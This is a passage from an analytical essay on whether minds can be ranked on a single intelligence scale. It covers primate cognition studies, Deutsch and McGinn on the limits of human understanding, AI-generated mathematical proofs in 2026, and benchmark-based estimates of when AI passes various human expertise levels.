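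Species can be placed on a single scale of intelligence if some do better than others across the board. One analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings. Great apes came top, and the factor was strongly correlated with brain size. In another analysis, which used reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and deception in 62 primate species, one factor explained 65 per cent of the variation. However, a study of 99 individual animals from seven primate species found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are too noisy, and some of the species too similar, for such a study to reveal one.

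This is reasonable evidence that primates can be roughly ranked on tasks like these. But most of the tasks test things humans do well, as Bräuer and colleagues complain, and none requires an animal to remember thousands of hiding places. A general factor is also compatible with specialised abilities, and Burkart and colleagues themselves think minds combine the two.

A general factor need not reflect a general ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call it "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which separate abilities help one another during development, and so become correlated without a common cause. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, mentions the simpler possibility that several tasks in a set all depend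 on associative learning.

Even a strong general factor in every animal species wouldn't show that machines belong on the same scale. Among people, good sprinters probably tend to be good jumpers, because both activities need powerful legs. A car is faster than any sprinter but can't jump. Correlations within a population depend on how its members work, and an AI system works differently from any animal.

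### Comparing minds by what they achieve

A better reply to Kelly doesn't depend on a general factor. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon remarked that nobody would rank dolphins, rabbits, moles, horses, bats and gibbons on one scale of locomotion. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* accepts that the same could be true of cognition, but points out that we can still measure an animal's speed or endurance, which matter a good deal when a predator is chasing its prey. Similarly, we can measure how well minds solve problems without knowing whether the results depend on one ability or many.

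If one mind does better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. If each does better at some tasks, their order depends on the weights, which the Legg–Hutter measure sets by formula. People would rank above nutcrackers (birds in the crow family) on almost any broad set of tasks. A dog could rank above or below a crow depending on the weights, and there may be no fact about which is more intelligent.

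A superintelligence is close to the first case, because it would be far ahead of people on virtually every task. The definition therefore still works despite the objection, and whether anyone can build such a machine is an empirical question. Kelly argues that nobody can, mainly because design always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. But a superintelligence only has to beat people, who face trade-offs too. It could also use far more resources. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, according to Kelly's *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), while an AI system can use a whole computing centre and call up specialised programs when it needs them. In that essay, Kelly is less certain than he was in 2017 and writes that we don't know whether intelligence has one dimension or many.

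### Which forecasts need a scale

Some forecasts do assume that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if intelligence can be divided into equal amounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Brock also criticizes, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extrapolated to AGI by 2027. The grades are in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. The same problem affects anyone who expects a larger AI model to bring a jump "as big as" the one from apes to humans.

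A forecaster can avoid this problem by extrapolating scores on a stated set of tasks, though the forecast then covers only those tasks. Forecasts about jobs can work this way. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which in effect weights tasks by their market price. Brock objects that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. That is a good reason not to treat the definition as an account of intelligence, but it doesn't affect a forecast of the translator's income.

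Forecasts of faster AI progress require even less, only that machines surpass people at AI research. Such machines could speed up the research however badly they did at other tasks, such as comforting a friend or remembering where seeds are buried. But AI research itself involves several tasks, including choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. If machines did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, recommend profiles of AI systems instead of rankings, because one system may be more accurate than another but worse at judging how certain it should be. For forecasts of faster progress, the most useful part of a profile is the research task the machines do worst, because that task limits how fast the research can go.

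## Whether there are ideas that humans could never understand

A machine could do every part of AI research better than people and still produce only results that people can follow once they see them. Or it could have ideas that no human ever grasps, just as no ape has grasped quantum theory. The second possibility requires a limit to human understanding somewhere beyond present-day science. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is no such limit, because humans are "universal explainers" who can come to understand anything that can be explained. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989) that humans cannot understand some truths, probably including how the brain produces consciousness.

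### The argument from universal machines

Deutsch starts from a discovery about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. Most of these machines do a single job, such as adding. A universal machine can read a description of any other machine from its tape and then do whatever that machine would do. For a new job, it needs only a new program and enough tape. An ordinary laptop is universal, apart from its limited memory. A better laptop runs programs faster, but it can't solve any problem that the old one couldn't solve with more time and memory.

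Deutsch extended the idea from calculations to physics. On his principle, a universal computer could simulate any physical process, including a supernova or the birth of a black hole, as Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains. He set out what this means for minds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

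1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. Thinking is a physical process, whether it happens in a brain or a machine.
3. The human brain is itself universal, so it could run any program that another mind runs. Only speed and memory could hold it back.
4. People can add speed and memory, if necessary with the same technology that makes the other mind fast.
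5. So no mind can understand something that people could not come to understand too.

Deutsch thinks this also applies to minds with special equipment. If aliens had a brain region for ideas beyond quantum mechanics, a person could instead use a device that computed the same signals.

These steps are about hardware, and a universal computer with the wrong program understands nothing. Deutsch therefore also needs a claim about software, that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing and humans have it. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, in whose view, according to Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, knowledge consists of conjectured explanations that survive attempts to refute them. Deutsch thinks a cat that opens a door by jumping on the handle is running a sophisticated inherited program, while a person telling a story by a campfire is doing the kind of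 thing scientists do. He sees this as a difference in kind, and if he is right, there is no further step of the same sort for a machine to take.

Deutsch's argument depends on the claim about software, which the theory of computation can't establish. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, even though its brain has much less memory. If being able to understand quantum theory after such changes counts as being able to understand it, then apes can understand it too, and the argument doesn't set humans apart. If it doesn't count, then a person who needed a new brain region to follow a superintelligence wouldn't count as able to understand it either. Humans differ from apes here only if they already have the right program.

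It is hard to see what evidence could count against Deutsch's theory that humans can understand any idea. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey couldn't manage tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the group is so large that the obstacle must be what they have learned and care about, since a man who never learns Mandarin still has a brain that could have learned it. He may be right about many of them. But if we explain every failure to understand as a failure to have learned the right things first, no failure can count against the theory.

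### Minds with blind spots

In his book, Deutsch adds that if people could never understand some part of reality, even with the help of computers, that part would be inexplicable, and believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural. McGinn's position shows why this doesn't follow. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of the theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the concept of an electron, but that doesn't make electrons supernatural. In the same way, an ordinary scientific theory could be true, and some other mind could understand it, even though no human ever will.

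McGinn builds on Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which elude them. Chomsky's example of a closed mind is a rat in a maze. Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but according to *Cognitive Capacity*, they can't learn one that requires them to turn right at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Humans are mammals too, so it would be surprising if they had no limits of this kind.

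But a person who has spotted the maze's rule can continue past branch 97 for as long as the pencil and paper last. A pencil wouldn't help the rat, because tools extend a mind only if it can already write rules down and follow them, and humans are the only animals known to do this. That is a good reason to think human limits are much further away than a rat's, but not to think that humans have none.

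The comparison with animals has another weakness. A monkey has never asked a question to which electrons are the answer, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. In the clear cases, the animal seems unable to grasp either the question or the answer, so being able to ask may be a sign that the answer is within reach. McGinn replies that children often appreciate a problem before they could formulate its solution. But children grow up, so their limit is temporary. His other example is an imaginary mind that can form concepts only of things it can perceive. It would notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. Such a mind seems possible, though nobody has found one.

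McGinn's more specific argument about consciousness is that some natural property of the brain explains it, but introspection can't reveal that property. Introspection shows a person what pain is like, but not how pain depends on neurons. He doesn't expect the study of the brain to reveal the property either. He also argues that a complete theory would have to explain the experiences of bats, which find their way by echoes. Anyone who understood the theory would then know what those experiences are like, and McGinn thinks humans can't know that. The claim that understanding the theory would bring this knowledge is doubtful, because someone born blind can learn in detail how eyes and brains produce vision without knowing what seeing is like. People might likewise understand a theory of consciousness and still be unable to imagine being a bat.

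He accepts that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and gives a good example of why. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought people would never discover what solidity ultimately is, because their senses don't show them the inner workings of matter. Physicists later overcame this limit on perception by conjecturing things nobody could see and testing the consequences, so it was not the limit on understanding that Locke took it to be.

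### From computing to understanding

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from what a brain can compute to what a person can understand. The simplest reason the two differ is time. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't be divided into two groups without one group containing a triple such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Each step is simple, but a person reading 20 characters a second would need more than 300,000 years to finish it. People know that the division first becomes impossible at 7,825, but not why. There may be no better explanation than the proof itself, in which case a superintelligence would understand why no better than people do.

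Unlimited time wouldn't be enough to guarantee understanding. A person could carry out every step of a Mandarin translation program by hand without knowing any Mandarin. Likewise, someone can check that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it without seeing why the theorem is true or what would happen if one assumption changed. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) compares understanding proofs with understanding software. In the 1980s he studied what it means to understand a program, partly from transcripts of programmers thinking aloud, and he hopes some of the lessons apply to proofs.

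One sign of understanding an idea is the ability to use it somewhere new. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in a large set of AI-generated proofs could do all sorts of new things with them. By this standard, a person who simulates a superintelligence with pencil and paper doesn't understand what it understands. Deutsch himself separates understanding from computing when he discusses functions that no computer can evaluate. If a law of physics contained such a function, he tells Patel, physicists could still name the function and study its properties. If people can understand something they can't compute, the ability to compute is a poor definition of the ability to understand.

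His best reply is that notes and tools do more than store information. In his book he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." New notation and concepts let people shorten long arguments. Someone who can't keep a thousand steps in mind may manage ten, if each stands for a hundred familiar steps. The learner in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model does something similar on a small scale by replacing a list with a rule. People can therefore understand much more than their memory span would suggest.

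Some explanations could be too big for humans to understand. Suppose the best account of an economy had a million interacting parts and couldn't be divided into pieces that make sense separately. It could still be far shorter than a full description of the economy, so it would be a real explanation. A mind with enough working memory could consider it all at once and see what would follow from a change. People could write the account down, check it and run it on a computer, but each of them would understand only fragments. Nobody knows whether any such explanation exists, but Turing's theory of computation doesn't rule it out.

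Brain enhancement could help here by giving people the memory they lack. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence and wouldn't show that human intelligence is universal. If the change were gradual, the enhanced person might well feel like the same person, so whether their intelligence still counts as human is partly a matter of definition. Either way, enhancement supports only the weaker claim that people or their descendants needn't stay behind a superintelligence forever, subject to whatever physical limits apply to every mind. People with today's brains might still be unable to understand a superintelligence, and they may well be the first who have to deal with one.

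### Mathematics that machines found first

Until recently there was little direct evidence about whether some ideas are beyond human understanding, because no other mind had produced ideas for people to try to understand. In 2026 AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. These results make it possible to ask whether people failed to find the answers because they couldn't have understood them.

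In one case, the answer was a formula. The Jacobian conjecture concerned rules that turn several numbers into several new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It implied that if such a rule is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, it must be reversible overall. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's AI model Fable produced a rule that turns *x*, *y* and *z* into

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

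*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The rule sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result isn't enough to tell which of the two points it came from. A reader can confirm this by hand in a few minutes, and a short calculation shows that the rule is reversible near every point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent computer check and is dated the same day as the announcement.

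Even after the check, it seems very unlikely that such a formula could work. For the rule to be reversible near every point, about 1,300 coefficients in a related polynomial have to cancel, while each of the three expressions has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. One day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why it works in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The construction multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear part, so three different pairs have the same product. But if the product changes only slightly, each root moves only slightly, and it stays clear which root belongs to the linear part. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, as the counterexample requires. Following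 this explanation gives a reader much more understanding than checking the arithmetic does.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a better test, because the proof was harder. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which there are *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. The hypothesis said that no method could avoid exponential growth, so that for some fixed *c* greater than 0, every method needs time of at least 2 to the power of *cn*. OpenAI's AI-generated algorithm has an exponent proportional to

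*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)

which eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Besides checking the proof, people simplified it and worked out some of its consequences. By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Bernardo Subercaseaux had already noticed a consequence for another kind of computation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2 to the power of 131,071 switches and rules, which is far more than any computer could store. The original paper doesn't mention this. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass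 had an elementary proof of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They credit themselves with its main ideas but call ChatGPT "invaluable" in working them out.

Other researchers have simplified AI proofs too. In early October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a simpler and stronger version of an Anthropic model's refutation of two other standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on the problem.

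So people can fail for decades to find something that they can understand within days. Some of the reasons have little to do with intelligence. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT adds in Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The long failure to explain consciousness is therefore weaker evidence that it is a mystery in Chomsky's sense, since people also failed for a long time to settle the Jacobian conjecture.

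The results support Deutsch less than they seem to, because these ideas were never very alien. People posed the problems, and the AI systems had learned from human mathematics. The Erdős result used known tools. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen writes that OpenAI's solution to a problem he had left open in 2016 starts where his paper stopped, though it also gets past the limitations of his approach.

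Some of the ideas are more surprising. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four aren't enough by building a network of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model then showed that five aren't enough either. It proved that if any five-colour solution existed, there would also be one of a better-behaved kind, and then ruled that kind out. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed that the model had instead searched for a larger network. He needs only two sentences to describe its actual strategy, though the proof of each part is much longer.

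### Proofs that people have not digested

If some AI results are beyond human understanding, they are most likely to be among the solutions to 372 problems that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counts 722 manuscripts and adds that the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

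One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her first reaction was that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and she called the code at the centre of the proof "some alien craziness". Yet she understood far more of it than an ape could understand of quantum theory. That same evening she could say which part was new and that it used a strange recursive construction, and she still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

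Much of the difficulty seems to come from the writing. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. He also reports that Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. 许 (2026), in the China Science Daily report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, writes that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, found the first version of its refutation completely unreadable. The group studying the refutation produced a clearer version before publication and plans one that people can read in full. Others then found much simpler proofs, so the first version was probably a bad explanation of an idea that people could understand.

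AI helped with much of this reading. Mathematicians who can use an idea themselves after an AI tutor explains it understand it as well as any student with a good teacher. But a fluent summary may make people feel they understand a proof when they don't. Simpler proofs and new consequences are better evidence of understanding than a reader's impression, and mathematicians haven't had time to produce them for most of the October papers.

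Even the Jacobian counterexample has a part that nobody has fully explained. Tao's construction works only if a certain slice of the space of linear and quadratic pairs has the same structure as the space of all triples *x*, *y*, *z*. He proves this by calculating with coordinates, but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. These gaps are small, and mathematicians have often had to accept similar ones in their own proofs.

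None of the 2026 results is a clear example of an idea that humans can't understand. But a few months of reading can't show that a proof will never make sense, and however many proofs people understand, they might not understand the next one. Theorems may also be the wrong place to look, because people can state the problems that these systems solve and could check a Lean proof one step at a time. An idea beyond human understanding might instead appear as a drug or an engine that a machine designed and that worked every time, though the best human experts couldn't design the next one even with every explanation the machine offered.

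## How wide the human range is, and how fast AI has crossed it

How long machines stay at roughly the human level depends partly on how wide the range of human ability is. If the range is narrow, machines may surpass the best humans almost as soon as they match mediocre ones, but if it is wide, people could live alongside machines of middling ability for decades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the human range of intelligence is very narrow. He said that people deal only with other people in everyday life, so they picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to their right. He put the idiot next to Einstein because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus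 and a cerebellum, and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the difference between the two.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed. When he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives a timeline for AI to cross the gap, which the essay doesn't. If AI reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, it might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

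That conclusion needs an extra assumption. Yudkowsky was comparing the designs of brains, whereas a forecaster wants to know how much work it takes to raise a machine from one level of performance to another. Two brains can be nearly identical in design and still perform very differently, so the history of AI is a better guide to the amount of work needed than anatomy is.

### Decades in chess and Go

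AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects some of that history. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly 40 years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, or less than 40 points a year. In Go, they took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. For the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI Impacts only guesses at a figure of at least a decade, because programs needed two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions past that of the best, and the full human range is probably at least four times as wide as that gap.

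How long AI took to cross the human range in Go depends a lot on the starting point. Alexander points out that in 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The whole climb took about 20 years, but the last part took only six months.

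Most of these cases are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. They also reflect both talent and practice, while Yudkowsky's claim was about natural ability. A chess beginner may be a brilliant person who has just learned the rules, so the 2,000 points between beginner and champion include years of study as well as any difference in natural ability.

AI Impacts gives some evidence from outside games that people's performance varies widely. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These comparisons leave out everyone who never became a scientist or entered the competition. They also don't separate general ability from training, motivation or luck, so we can't use them to measure how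 far apart the underlying minds are.

### How similar brains could perform so differently

Harmful mutations could explain why human performance varies so widely even though human brains are so similar. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes the damaging ones only gradually, so everybody carries some. If each one lowered performance by 1 per cent (an invented figure), someone with 69 more of them than a neighbour would perform about half as well (0.99 to the power of 69), although both brains would have the same parts in the same places.

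AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random piece of a machine, which makes the machine worse but doesn't mean that it was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has nearly the same structure as a healthy one, but nobody would infer that an AI at the level of a dead human is close to one at the level of a living human.

If this is right, Yudkowsky can't infer from similar anatomy that AI will cross the range quickly. His critics can't infer much from human variation either, because we should expect people to vary whether or not intelligence is hard to improve. AI Impacts accepts this, so its case for a slow crossing depends mainly on the games.

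Alexander found the mutation argument incomplete, because it still seemed to him that a mouse must be much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. He considered three other explanations.

One explanation is that people play chess with brains built for other things. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may be doing something similar, while strong ones have found a way to use more of the brain's real power. This would explain why early programs could compete with people at chess at all, but it fits driving less well. Driving depends on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do, yet Alexander's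 impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had also been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possibility is that the machines were never uniformly at the human level. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than a person and never gets lost, but it copes badly with ice or an animal on the road, so its average performance falls within the human range. Alexander thought this was true but found it surprising that the averages so often fell there. A reader, alexsloat, replied in the comments on Slate Star Codex that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance. This explains much of the coincidence, since nobody organises a match between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

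Alexander's last explanation is that humans really are far beyond other animals, so even small flaws create large gaps between people. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot seven and a half years later. It would need another 37 and a half years to reach Einstein.

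He looked for a real measure that might support such a scale. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That span of 450 isn't much smaller than the difference of 550 to 775 between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. He also tried a measure that relates brain size to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Without an agreed unit, there is no right way to compare the gaps between these scores. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger by ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (5 against 2).

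### Language models and people on one scale

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, attempt almost any task a person can write down, so they are a better test than chess programs of how AI crosses the human range in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems and reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they are matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields.

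Putting dates on this is difficult, because each benchmark (a standard test for AI) covers only a narrow band of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero, and a few years later strong ones all score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale. They give each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and assume that the model's score will be

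1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 per cent. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should get 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known results, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

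The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Capability also closely tracked the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index had no score for humans when Epoch launched it, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

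General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* fills this gap by using human scores from earlier studies to enter groups of people as if they were AI models. Its units differ slightly from those of Ho and colleagues because it leaves out some benchmarks and has a different zero point. The dates in the table show when a line through the best AI models' scores crosses each group's score.

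| Group | Who took the tests | Capability | AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Paid online workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists with PhDs or professional experience | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | The best human scores on record | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

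The step from average human to skilled generalist is 0.99 units over 14 months, or 0.85 units a year. The next step, to domain expert, is 1.00 units over 15 months, or 0.80 units a year. Top performers are another 1.99 units up, which AI would cover in 28 months at 0.85 units a year, reaching their level in September 2027. The Policy Lab's own line gives October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The rate looks steady because all these dates come from a single straight line, not from observations of when AI passed each group.

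On a benchmark where a domain expert would score 50 per cent, with a steepness of 1, an average human would score about 12 per cent, a skilled generalist 27 per cent and a top performer 88 per cent. Human scores therefore span most of the test, and the best AI models took nearly two and a half years to climb from 12 per cent to 50. That is far longer than Alexander's one day, but far shorter than the 40 years chess took.

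### How good the human scores are

Most of the human groups have only two to four scores. One of the skilled generalists' scores comes from a single computer science PhD student, who got 40 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. The top performers have two scores, both 90 per cent. One is from the best player of GeoBench, a test with images, and the other is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who took the same test as the PhD student. In an August 2026 update, the medallist was reclassified as a domain expert. The interval around October 2027 does not include this kind of uncertainty. If the top performers' overall score were wrong by half a unit, the date would move by about seven months.

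The gap between generalists and experts may also be exaggerated. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, experts scored 70 or 81 per cent, depending on the study, while people with or working towards PhDs in other subjects scored 22 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The test's makers chose questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, so part of the gap comes from that selection.

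A bigger problem is that the Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for AI models. When it included them, the average human scored above the domain experts, because online workers had mostly taken the easy tests, generalists had mostly taken the difficult science tests, and the scale measures how hard a test is for AI. Removing the eight tests restored the expected order but also removed the tasks on which ordinary people are furthest ahead of AI. "Late 2022" is therefore when AI passed the average human on technical and scientific questions, not on everything an average human can do.

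One reader objected that AI can't have passed the average human, since average humans still have jobs. Domenech, who wrote the analysis, replied that it shows only that the leading models were more accurate than experts on these closed-ended tests. Results from Epoch suggest that this limit matters. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They think benchmarks make AI look better at real work than it is, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the index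 still fell short of the standard Epoch expects from its employees.

### Four skills instead of one

The obvious way to bring back the eight missing benchmarks is to measure several abilities instead of putting every skill on a single scale. By late August 2026 there was a version that gave each test-taker, human or AI, four separate abilities. Each benchmark has four weights for how much it depends on each ability. The calculation compares the weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities with the benchmark's difficulty, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. It also allows for guessing, so nobody's expected score on a four-option exam falls below 25 per cent.

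The four abilities came out of the calculation, and the researchers then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The four-ability version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than the single scale did. The table shows where this version placed the best AI models in August 2026 and its forecasts for when they would pass other human groups.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models in August 2026 | Projection |
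|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above average humans, roughly level with skilled generalists, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, very hard mathematics | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects | Roughly level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
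| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown | None |

The best AI models led human specialists by a wide margin in science. On one chemistry test, specialists got 43 per cent and the best model got 81 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, the best model got 95 per cent. But every AI model released since 2023 scored above all the human groups on this ability, which is hard to believe if the scores measure skill at science. These tests reward remembering facts from across a whole discipline, and a language model has been trained on far more of any discipline than a specialist has read.

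People were ahead on the older question-and-answer tests only because developers had stopped using those tests. Nobody had run the tests that best define this ability on a leading model since mid-2024, when most scores were already around 90 per cent.

The forecasts for the other two abilities use little human data. The data include no human scores from the three benchmarks that best define agentic capabilities. The closest available score is 72 per cent, by computer science students on a test of operating unfamiliar software. No expert or top performer had taken the three puzzle tests that define fluid intelligence. The calculation estimates how well these groups would do from their results on other tests and a rule that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. That rule is questionable for puzzles, since a doctorate in chemistry doesn't obviously make anyone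 better at spotting patterns in coloured grids.

Such rules were necessary because most test-takers hadn't taken most of the benchmarks, so only 6 per cent of the table of scores is filled in. With so many blanks, quite different sets of abilities explain the known scores equally well, and the first attempts didn't produce a single answer. The researchers therefore added the ranking of human groups and an assumption that each new release in a family of AI models tends to be better than the last.

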